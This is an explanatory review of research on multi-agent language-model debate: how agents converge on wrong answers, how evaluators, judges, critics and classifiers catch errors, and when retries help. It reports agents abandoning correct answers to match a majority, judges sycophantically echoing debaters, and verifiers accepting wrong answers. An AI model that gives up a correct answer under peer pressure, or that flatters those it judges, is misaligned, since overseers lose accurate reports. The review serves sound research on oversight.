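# Restarting or reflecting in multi-agent debate after an evaluator rejects the agreed answer: what it corrects and what it costs

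## How agents debate and how they come to agree on a wrong answer

Multi-agent debate is a method of answering questions with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several agents, which can be copies of one model or different models, answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This is meant to expose mistakes in any one agent's reasoning, and fairly often it does. But the agents can also settle on the same wrong answer, and then nothing inside the debate flags the error, since the debate often stops once they agree. One remedy is to have an evaluator outside the debate check the answer. If the evaluator rejects it, the agents try again, either from scratch or after looking at what went wrong. Whether the second attempt is worthwhile depends a good deal on how the first one failed.

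### The standard procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of debate that later work treats as the basic one. Each agent first answers the question alone, with its reasoning written out. A script then copies the other agents' replies into a new prompt for each agent. For school mathematics, the prompt offers those replies as additional information, repeats the problem and asks for a single number at the end. Every agent writes a new answer, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the designer has set. A round is one pass in which every agent writes one message. Du and colleagues count the first answers as round one, while some other papers start from zero. All the agents have the same task of getting the answer right, and none is told which answer to defend.

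Words like "agree" and "persuade" here describe patterns in the agents' outputs and don't imply human-like understanding or intent. Two agents agree when their outputs match. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about "planning" and "negotiating".

Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent scored 67%, a majority vote among agents that never saw each other's work scored 69%, and debate scored 82%. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85% and the vote 81%, but each figure has an error margin of nearly four points, so the gap is weak evidence that debate does better there.

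Debate can lead to the right answer even when every agent was wrong at first. In one problem from the same paper, the agents must work out how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute when a forced restart at the 40% mark takes twenty minutes and the download has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Google's Bard answered 100, because neither had counted the whole second download. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160 minutes.

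Debate costs more than asking a model once. Three agents over two rounds make six calls, where a call is one request to a model and its reply. Providers bill by the token, which is roughly a short word or part of one, and they count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. In a revision round, each of three agents reads two other answers for every one it writes. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) identifies this imbalance as a built-in expense of debate.

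### How a debate settles on one answer

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three main ways to turn the agents' last messages into a single answer. A majority vote takes the answer that most agents gave. A judge, usually another language model, decides the answer itself. Under consensus, the debate runs until no agent disagrees. Nearly every system also caps the number of rounds, because agents that never converge would otherwise continue forever. Tillmann adds that papers sometimes mean different things by "consensus", and that it is sometimes hard to tell from a majority vote.

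*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 141 studies that describe 151 designs. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decides in 39.1%. A few designs try for collective agreement first and use a judge only if that fails. Only 97 designs specify the rule for picking the answer. Among those, the most common rules are majority voting (46.4%), consensus (20.6%) and a judge's weighing of the arguments (13.4%).

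Those figures probably understate how much depends on unanimity, because a design can use voting and still end the discussion as soon as everyone agrees. *RECONCILE* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) works this way. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each give an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. They then discuss for up to three rounds, stopping early if all three agree, and a vote weighted by confidence decides the team's answer. A question therefore takes three, six or nine calls, depending on how soon the agents agree.

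Liang, He and colleagues (2023) introduced the judge in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They had noticed that a single model, once confident of an answer, tends to keep it however often it is asked to reflect, so they wanted a second debater to challenge it. One debater argues the affirmative side, and the other is told to disagree and give its own reasons and answer. After each round, the judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged and, if so, ends the debate. If none has emerged after three rounds, the judge has to extract an answer from the debate record.

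The term "debate" also refers to a fully adversarial procedure in which two models argue for fixed opposing sides and a judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version with human judges in 2018 as a way of checking the accuracy and safety of powerful AI systems. Motger and colleagues describe another in which one debater must defend the correct answer and its opponent the strongest incorrect one. Debaters with fixed sides cannot agree on a wrong answer because they never agree, so their debate goes wrong only when the judge chooses the wrong side. Liang and colleagues' design falls between the two kinds of debate, since its debaters take sides but are told that the objective is to find the correct answer, and one may concede to the other. The problem described next arises in debates where the agents are free to converge.

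### False consensus

A false consensus occurs when the agents agree on a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues used a puzzle that shows how this can happen, taken from a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3 metres per second. What is her average speed over the whole walk? The right answer is 1.5 metres per second, because the climb takes three times as long as the descent.

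Suppose agents A and B each take the midpoint of 1 and 3 and answer 2, while agent C works out the times and answers 1.5. In the next round, C's prompt contains two short, confident solutions that give 2, and C changes its answer to 2. A and B each see one answer that matches their own and one that doesn't, and they keep their answers. All three agents now agree on 2, so the debate stops.

A plain vote on the first answers would have been wrong too, but whoever runs the system could have seen from the 2–1 split that the question was doubtful. The extra round removed that sign, because a 3–0 result looks exactly like the result on an easy question. The initial majority also usually prevails, as it did in this example. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that when groups went from 2–1 to unanimous, the final answer matched the initial majority's in 73–83% of cases.

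It matters whether any agent starts with the right answer, and sometimes none does. In one of Du and colleagues' transcripts, Jack has 60 dishes and half as many socks, while Peter has twice Jack's socks and half Jack's dishes. That makes 60, 30, 60 and 30, or 180 items in all. Both agents start by adding only 60, 30 and 30 to get 120. Neither has the right answer to offer the other, and they spend the next two rounds telling each other that 120 is correct.

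Chen and colleagues call this an echo chamber. They print a debate among several copies of ChatGPT in which the first answer is wrong and every agent keeps it to the end, which they attribute to the lack of feedback from a different model. One hand-picked transcript is weak evidence, but their measurements also support this explanation. On StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, their method scored 79.0% with three different models and 72.2% with three copies of ChatGPT. They also measured how similar the agents' first explanations were. The similarity among three copies of ChatGPT was slightly closer to that of a single model paraphrasing itself than to that of three different models.

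Some of the seven-point gain may have come from including a stronger model in the mixed team, since Claude 2 scored higher than ChatGPT on that test when each worked alone (73.7% to 67.3%). Still, if agents built on one model tend to make the same mistakes, most designs have this problem. Motger and colleagues found that all the agents share an underlying model in 81.5% of published designs.

In the other form of false consensus, an agent starts with the right answer. In another of Du and colleagues' transcripts, the agents must work out how many people attended a concert, given that Courtney's figure of 48 is 20% too high. One agent sets 1.2 times the true number equal to 48 and gets 40, which is correct. The other takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. In the next round, the first agent says the second agent's solution is incorrect but then does the same calculation itself. By the third round,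 both agents answer 38, rounding down because the number of people must be whole.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 cases in which the agents disagreed at the start. After three rounds of debate, the agents in 469 cases (23.9%) had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Agents can disagree without any of them being right, so this is an upper bound on the number of these cases in which they unanimously abandoned a right answer. The count also excludes cases where the agents shared a wrong answer from the start. *The Cost of Consensus*, which tested small open models, found a gap of up to 32.3% between what the teams had worked out correctly at some point and what they finally answered.

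An agent that abandons its answer may be giving in to peer pressure, as people often say, or it may be changing its answer simply because it was asked twice. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates the two by asking the same agent again, first without showing it any peer responses, then with the peers' answers, and then with their reasoning as well. Only changes beyond the rate in the first condition can be attributed to the peers.

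Some evidence suggests that an agent that gives in to its peers still retains what it knew. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously asserted a wrong answer, and the researchers then looked inside the model for the intermediate fact behind the agent's own earlier answer. They hid or removed that answer so that the agent could not reread it. In all four models tested, agents that had given in still carried the fact. This suggests that the agents agreed less than their stated answers implied, and that a fresh attempt might recover the right answer, though the experiment did not test that.

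Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a unanimous answer is still more likely to be right than a disputed one. Among the questions that went to discussion, accuracy rose as more of them reached consensus. But a unanimous wrong answer looks the same as a unanimous right one, and the agents are poor judges of which they have reached. Du and colleagues noted that their agents would confidently affirm that a wrong final answer was correct and consistent with all the other agents' answers.

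### Sending the agents back

So the verdict has to come from an evaluator, which is anything that accepts or rejects the debate's answer without being one of the debaters, such as another model acting as judge, the tests that a piece of code must pass, or a person who knows the subject. If the evaluator rejects the answer, the agents make another attempt, where an attempt is one whole debate from first answers to final answer. In a blank restart they see only the original question, while in a restart with feedback they also see the evaluator's reasons for the rejection. The alternative to restarting is reflection, in which the agents revise while looking at the failed answer or a written diagnosis of it. Liang and colleagues' judge already does part of this, since its "no" sends the debaters into another round, but they can still see the whole argument so far.

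On the hill puzzle, a blank restart gives the agents another try. C found the right method once, so this time two agents might find it, or C might keep it. A blank restart looks less promising for the socks and dishes. Both agents left out the same 60 the first time, and the same model given the same question may well do so again unless the evaluator can point out the missing items. Blank restarts would probably help most when an agent found the right answer and then abandoned it, and feedback when the agents shared the mistake from the start.

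Either way, the number of model calls grows quickly. Three agents debating for two rounds make six calls, and a judge model's verdict adds a seventh. If the judge rejects the answer, a full retry with a second verdict brings the total to fourteen. If the first answer was correct (a false rejection), the seven extra calls can at best return to it.

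## Why more rounds of the same debate rarely undo a wrong agreement

A full retry doubles the number of calls, while another round of debate among three agents takes only three calls and needs no evaluator. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that extra rounds seldom help once the agents have settled on a wrong answer. Most of the disagreement disappears the first time they reconsider, and few agents change their answers after that. Some groups do recover without help, but usually only a minority of those that start out wrong.

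### One round removes most of the disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct. The models first voted without seeing each other's work, then debated for three rounds. In each round, every model saw the other six verdicts from the round before, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again. A full set of tests for each program established which verdicts were right. Shu dropped every program for which any reply lacked a readable verdict, which left 291.

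The models' first votes were unanimous on 39.5% of these 291 programs. That rose to 95.2% after one round of debate and 99.3% after three. The majority answers hardly changed, with 24 wrong at the start and 22 at the end. At least one model had voted against the majority on 16 of the original 24 errors, but by round three all 22 errors were unanimous. The third round changed only two of 2,037 individual verdicts, so a fourth or fifth would probably have changed little.

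The lost dissent was a weaker warning than "16 out of 24" makes it seem, because most correct verdicts had dissenters too. The majority was wrong in about 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. A close vote was a better warning. Across all 600 programs, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the models split 4–3 and 85.5% of the time otherwise.

Shu also tested whether an outside check could change the majority vote before and after debate. The check ran each program on a fifth of its tests, and its pass or fail result replaced one model's vote. Shu replaced each of the seven models in turn on all 291 programs, which gave 2,037 substitutions per round. Eight substitutions changed the majority on the first votes, all from wrong to right, but none changed it after one, two or three rounds of debate.

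This is partly because replacing one vote in seven can change the result only when the vote is 4–3, and the number of 4–3 votes fell from ten to two after one round and then to zero. The eight corrections also came from just two programs, so the debate lost little. An evaluator that can reject an answer outright doesn't need a close vote, but it has to work out which answers to reject, and after a debate the votes no longer help with that. When Shu let the partial tests overrule any majority after the debate, they changed three verdicts, two of them for the worse.

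The dropped programs were more disputed than the rest. Of those that dropped out in the first round of debate, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed in, so the results mostly describe the easier cases. One model produced most of the unreadable replies, and the pattern held without it. The pattern also held in a smaller test on 141 competition math problems, where one round raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

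### Why the agents converge

Fast agreement would be less worrying if the agents were convincing each other with good arguments. To test whether they were, Shu reran the first round of debate from the same starting votes but changed what the models saw. The comparison covers 280 programs, and 43.2% of the starting votes were unanimous.

| What each model saw before voting again | Unanimous votes | Share of the full debate's rise |
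|---|---|---|
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| The other models' real verdicts, without reasoning | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| The real verdicts with reasoning (full debate) | 93.9% | 100% |

About four-fifths of the rise in agreement came from asking each model to look again, with no information about the others. The others' reasoning contributed only the last 4.3 percentage points. Showing the models random verdicts didn't speed up agreement, but 89.5% of the verdicts that changed moved to the side the made-up majority favoured. In the real debate, 96.3% of changes went towards the majority. One model correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

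A second look doesn't always produce as much agreement as it did in Shu's experiment, where a single one made at least 71% of the split votes unanimous. *Who Convinced Whom?* ran debates among three copies of a small open model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn. For comparison, other copies reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. On questions that had split the copies at the start, 94–99% of the debating groups were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% of the groups whose copies worked separately.

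The difference probably comes from the set-up. Shu's models chose between two verdicts and were set to give their most probable reply each time. The copies often had more than two options, and their replies included some randomness, which would tend to keep the agents' answers different. So in ordinary debates, the second look may matter less than it did for Shu, and the other agents' messages may matter more.

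The two studies also differ on how much the arguments matter. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, a peer's reasoning with the final answer removed shifted Qwen agents' preferences more than twice as far as the peer's answer alone. This conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Shu's models saw only a short extract of each argument, and an argument usually reveals its answer even without the last line.

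Agents are often persuaded before they have written anything themselves. The researchers made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among agents that later changed their answer, this immediate answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. When agents reconsidered alone, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript therefore comes after the choice it appears to support, so another round is unlikely to reverse that choice.

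Telling the agents to care about being right doesn't seem to help either. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) told agents that they would receive a payoff for every correct answer and should maximise it. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as they had with the ordinary prompt, and in many cases more often. With the ordinary prompt, agents abandoned right answers most often when no other agent shared their answer.

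The same researchers formed ten different teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on three sets of questions. After two rounds of debate, the majority answer was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of these gaps are within the margin of error, and the models are weak by current standards. The worst result, a fall from 40% to 28% on general-knowledge questions, came from a team with two copies of Mistral, the weakest of the three models. Teams of only GPT-4o-mini changed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on every set.

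### How three agents come to count as one

A majority vote corrects errors only if the agents tend to make different ones. If all three are always right or wrong together, asking three is no better than asking one. *Who Convinced Whom?* turns this into a number, the effective number of independent voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' results on the same question. If their results are independent, ρ is 0 and the three agents count as three independent agents. If they always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.5.

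On questions where the agents had first disagreed, three debating agents counted as 1.15–1.33 voters after three rounds, depending on the model. In separate runs on 600 of the questions, they counted as only 1.02–1.07 after twelve rounds, while agents that reconsidered alone still counted as 1.70–2.10. A low figure means that the second and third agents' agreement adds almost no evidence. It doesn't mean the answers are bad, since three agents that are always right together would also count as one.

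In these long debates, no agent changed its answer after the first round in 70–90% of the groups, depending on the model. Between the sixth and eleventh rounds, the agents produced about eight million tokens, but the results changed by only half a point.

When the first vote was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups unanimously agreed on that same wrong answer after three rounds of debate 76% of the time. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama. The initial majority's tendency to prevail, described earlier, was about as strong in groups that ended up wrong as in groups that ended up right, except with Llama, where it was stronger in the wrong ones. This suggests that agents usually reach a false consensus by confirming an error that most of them had already made.

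Compared with a vote on the first answers, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, though the Llama gain is uncertain. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than among agents working alone, so anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would accept more wrong answers.

### When a group recovers on its own

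*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that debates can fix their own mistakes. In each debate, three copies of one model debated a difficult multiple-choice question for three rounds. Across 6,525 debates with four small open models, 804 wrong majorities became right and 251 right majorities became wrong. Always keeping the first vote would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points.

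So it would be a mistake to stop every debate early for fear of a false consensus, but most wrong majorities survived. Judging by the models' starting accuracy, there were about 3,400 wrong majorities, and the agents corrected roughly 24% of them. Some of these majorities weren't actual agreements. When all three agents gave different answers, the scoring rule treated the alphabetically first one as the "majority", and about one vote in ten involved a tie in the part of the data that Li and colleagues checked.

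A follow-up experiment counted ties separately and used models that reason at length before answering. On the same kind of multiple-choice question, groups corrected between 3% and 16% of wrong majorities, depending on the model. On hard competition mathematics they corrected between 14% and 33%, though each model had only 40 to 80 wrong majorities to correct. The rate was possibly higher in mathematics because an agent can often check an answer by working through the problem again, which is harder when the question depends on remembering a fact. These counts include both 2–1 majorities and unanimous ones, which are presumably harder to undo.

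The strength of the models matters too. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. A team of agents must work out who is who from the characters' statements. The agents debate one character at a time, and each may revise its view after seeing the others'.

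Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that started in a wrong majority ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time, and GPT-5 mini agents did so 30.0% of the time. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate in one of its teams was only 3.6%. Agents that started in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues found that moves from a wrong majority to the right answer were fairly rare, but had the strongest positive association with a team's final accuracy of all the changes of position they tracked. The association was even stronger on larger puzzles.

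Debating for longer didn't reliably produce such reversals. A second full pass through the puzzle had no detectable effect on accuracy. Teams that started without a clear majority correctly identified a larger share of the characters, by about 8.5 percentage points. That is a correlation, but it fits the other evidence that agents make more use of a debate before they have settled on an answer.

In this study, the share of six-character puzzles solved completely rose from 6% to 47%. However, a supervising model such as GPT-5 broke any ties at the end, and none of the experiments had agents go through the same steps alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the supervisor or from the extra time spent on each character.

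Mixed teams may recover more often than copies of one model, though the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues tested three mixed teams on 200 questions each, and the teams corrected 19 of 52, 9 of 43 and 7 of 57 wrong starting positions. Three copies of GLM-4.6 corrected 5 of 48. Each mixed team had 20 to 28 ties in its starting votes, so part of the difference may come from teams that hadn't yet agreed on an answer.

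Continuing every debate in the hope of a late correction will also lose some right answers. Of the 253 correct majorities that broke down across all of Li and colleagues' main debates, 104 did so in the second or third round.

### What a restart has to bring back

In another round of the same debate, every message the agents read supports the same answer, so something else has to prompt new disagreement. A restart does this by collecting new first answers. Another option is to save the original answers before the agents exchange messages, which preserves any early disagreement.

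*Silent Dissent* found that agents that give in to their peers can still retain the fact behind their own answer, which a restart may be able to use. One of its questions asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The agent answers Madrid, the scripted peers answer Rome, and the unspoken fact is that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain. With three peers, between 8% and 90% of agents gave in, depending on the model.

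For agents that gave in, the researchers compared how often the unspoken fact and an unrelated fact ranked among the model's top 100 candidate tokens. The gap was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma and only 3 for Llama. When the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer, the gap was between 25 and 43 points in all four models. The trace of the unspoken fact seems to weaken over time. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in at every round, the gap fell from 86 points in the first round to 54 in the third.

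The model can also still be able to use the fact. When the researchers artificially strengthened it inside the model, the original answer came back in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. This had no effect in Gemma or Llama. A restart may not work as well, because it changes only what the model reads.

But clearing only part of the transcript could backfire. When *Silent Dissent* hid the agent's own earlier answer but left the peers' answers in view, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. In Llama, it fell from 90% to 71%. For at least some models, seeing their own earlier answer seems to keep them from joining the majority.

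Saving the first answers is the easiest precaution, because the agents have to produce them anyway. Shu recommends running any outside check on those answers, before the agents take a second look or see each other's verdicts. Recording the size of the split is also useful, since the 4–3 votes were wrong more than twice as often as the rest. But in 8 of the 24 original errors, all seven models were wrong from the start. Saved votes would not have exposed those errors, and an evaluator that checked only disputed answers would have missed them.

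## Choosing the evaluator and allowing for its mistakes

An evaluator can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. A false rejection wastes a retry and may lead the agents to replace the right answer with a wrong one. If the evaluator accepts a wrong answer the agents agreed on, that answer stands even if a retry would have corrected it, because only a rejection triggers a retry.

### When a retry raises accuracy

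Let a be the debate's accuracy, s the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects, and f the share of right answers that it rejects. Among the rejected answers, let g be the chance that a retry turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h the chance that it keeps a right answer right. Suppose that the new answer always replaces the old one. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so retries fix (1 − a)sg of all answers. They spoil af(1 − h). This gives:

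new accuracy = a + (1 − a)sg − af(1 − h)

With a = 0.8, s = 0.6, f = 0.1, g = 0.3 and h = 0.85, a debate on 1,000 questions gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The evaluator rejects 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones, so 20% of the answers are retried, and two in five of those were already right. The retries correct 36 wrong answers and make 12 right ones wrong, which raises accuracy by 2.4 points to 82.4%. The evaluator accepts the other 80 wrong answers, so accuracy couldn't exceed 92% even if every retry gave the right answer.

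The same evaluator would make a more accurate debate worse. If a is 0.95 and nothing else changes, it rejects 30 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. The retries then correct nine wrong answers but replace about 14 right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy falls by half a percentage point. With these rates, retries stop helping once the debate is about 92% accurate.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) states the condition without requiring the value of a. Retries help when the share of rejected answers that are wrong exceeds (1 − h) / (g + 1 − h). In the first example, 60% of the rejected answers are wrong, well above the threshold of one third.

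Hegde's own experiment barely cleared the break-even threshold. A single Llama 2 model, weak by current standards, solved 27.8% of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. A trained detector then rejected 540 of its answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. The retries fixed only 58 of these and spoiled 50 of the 67 right answers that had been rejected. At those rates, 85.9% of the rejected answers had to be wrong for retrying to break even. The net gain was eight questions, well within chance. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 with the same number of retries. On a separate set of 400 questions, retrying a random selection lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

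The retries kept only a quarter of the right answers that the detector had rejected, probably because the model had reached those answers with some luck. Estimates of h should therefore be based on rejected answers, because the agents may repeat their other right answers far more reliably.

The chance of a repair can also be much higher than in Hegde's experiment. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies the same formula to claims about molecular formulas. At first, 22% of the claims were wrong. The verifier caught 82% of these, and retries fixed 97% of those caught, because the new prompt contained the correct reference value. The formula predicts that 4.5% of claims would still be wrong, and about 4% were.

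Few evaluators have access to the correct value, but many can give some feedback on what went wrong. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that edit code for drawings, recommends testing an evaluator's verdicts and its feedback separately, because an evaluator can score answers well and still give unhelpful feedback. The verdicts determine s and f, while the feedback affects g and h.

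### A judge of the same kind as the debaters

Another copy of the debaters' model is the easiest evaluator to add. It needs one more call and no preparation, although that call can be long if the evaluator has to read the whole debate. It is given the question, the answer and the arguments, but no information that the debaters lacked. On the hill puzzle, an evaluator that also takes the midpoint of the two speeds will accept 2 metres per second.

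In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake for several small open models. Four judged their own solutions to grade-school maths problems. A fifth, trained to grade mathematical reasoning, judged another model's solutions to competition problems. The last column below shows the formula's result at the measured rates, with a, g and h kept at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.85.

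| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Calculated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, judging itself | 56% | 17% | +1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging itself | 28% | 5% | +1.1 points |
| Mistral-7B, judging itself | 29% | 11% | +0.4 points |
| Llama-3-8B, judging itself | 64% | 61% | −3.5 points |
| Model trained to grade mathematics | 89% | 12% | +3.9 points |

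Llama caught more wrong answers than the other self-judging models, but it rejected right answers almost as often. It would send back 62% of all answers, and about four in five of those would be right. The share of wrong answers a judge catches is therefore of little use without the share of right answers it rejects. The trained grader did best even though it came from the same model family as the solver, so training may matter more than independence, though this grader was tested on different problems.

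Loops with a poor verifier have done harm in practice too. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a system that answered questions about medical images, then checked and revised its answers over five turns. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. In 87.7% of the cases that began with a wrong answer, the verifier accepted a wrong answer at some point. A better verifier cut that share to 42.7% and gave higher final accuracy, mostly by preventing damage.

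*ReFlect* (2026) reports similarly high rates of false acceptance, between 76% and 98%, for nine ways of checking answers, including running code and asking a different model, on 300 long reasoning problems. When the system did reflect, it reached a right answer in only 5–16% of cases. Retries can do little about such errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) notes that a correction loop removes errors only where the verifier has some ability to detect them, and recommends a verifier whose mistakes don't coincide with those of the model it checks.

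### A different or stronger judge

The obvious way to follow that advice is to use a judge from another developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and estimated how much accuracy would rise if a solver kept trying until a judge accepted its answer. After enough attempts, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. The estimated gains were largest with judges from a different model family and smallest when models judged themselves.

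Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models gain little from judging themselves because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

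Other evidence is less encouraging about using a judge from a different developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges made largely the same mistakes as cheaper, faster models that grade work against a set of criteria. Both studies concern judgements of quality, whereas Lu and colleagues used questions with definite answers, which may explain the conflict. For a debate about a maths problem, a judge from another family is still probably the better choice, but its agreement with the debaters is not independent confirmation.

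### Judges that go along with the debaters

A judge that reads the arguments can also be swayed by them. Yao, Shang and colleagues studied this tendency, known as sycophancy, in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), using debates between two or three agents built on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The agents debated for five rounds, and Qwen3-32B then chose the final answer. When the agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right, the judge picked a wrong answer 31–59% of the time, depending on the team and the questions.

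Another model rated how far each judge had echoed the debaters without reasoning for itself. On common-sense questions, judges rated as echoing more picked wrong answers more often (a correlation of 0.64). But rewriting the judge's instructions, in eight steps from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker", had little effect on accuracy, so asking a judge to be less agreeable seems an unreliable fix.

Adding the judge still raised accuracy in all 14 comparisons with debates without one. The gains were only 0.5–1.9 points with three debaters, and some may reflect the judge's strength, since Qwen was the better of the two models. The judge also had to choose one of the debaters' answers, so it could not reject a false consensus. Liang and colleagues' judge can do so by ruling that no correct solution has emerged.

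### Helping a weak judge with a critic

When the debaters are the strongest models available, a model judge can be at most as strong as they are. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic can make up for this. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle. Another copy chose whether to agree with the solution and argued for its position, and a weaker model then judged the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only the proposer.

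The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3–10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about as common. The other two pairings showed no measurable benefit. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same study, the researchers conclude that debate helped only when the judge was above a capability threshold.

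That threshold depends on more than how many problems a judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles by itself and benefited from the critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't benefit. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty. The successful pairings were more clearly distinguished by a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and by a judge that checked the critic's claims.

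In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges checked less once they had its comments. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share that involved its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to tell whether these habits matter separately from general capability.

One programming problem shows how a critic can help a judge check an answer. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposed program allowed some sums that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum must be at least 2n − 1 for a tree with n nodes. The judge then tested the program with three nodes and a sum of three, saw that the minimum was five, and rejected it.

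In another problem, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the code handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program.

The critic's first message provided nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Evaluating an existing answer with one critique and one verdict adds only two calls, so it takes fairly little extra computation. Rebuttals may be more useful in training, where *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge. Urging the judge to be sceptical did not help either, as Elasky and colleagues found that their sceptical prompt greatly increased false rejections without a matching fall in false acceptances.

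### A classifier trained on debate logs

A debate's record also contains clues that can be used without understanding the question, such as which agents changed position and which brought new arguments. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, compared a classifier built on such clues with a judge model. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six tests and then debated for two rounds. They ended in a 2–1 split on 39.1% of the questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. Siding with the lone agent only when it was right would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

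GPT-4o read the full debates and could overturn the majority. It did so correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. He et al. attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. One of the debaters was a smaller version of GPT-4o.

The classifier uses 22 features to estimate how likely the minority is to be right, and overturns the majority only when that probability is high. It made 39 correct changes and nine wrong ones, for a gain of 1.71 points. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by assessing the quality of the arguments. Without those eight, the gain was 1.43 points, so most of it came from the features describing how the agents had behaved.

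The gain may be somewhat overstated because He and colleagues tuned the classifier's cut-off separately for each test, using the same predictions that they then scored, and one test had only 33 split debates. With the best single cut-off for all six tests, the gain was 1.08 points. The classifier costs little to run, apart from the GPT-4o calls for those eight features, but training it requires a few hundred debates with known answers. It also ignores unanimous debates, so it can't detect a false consensus.

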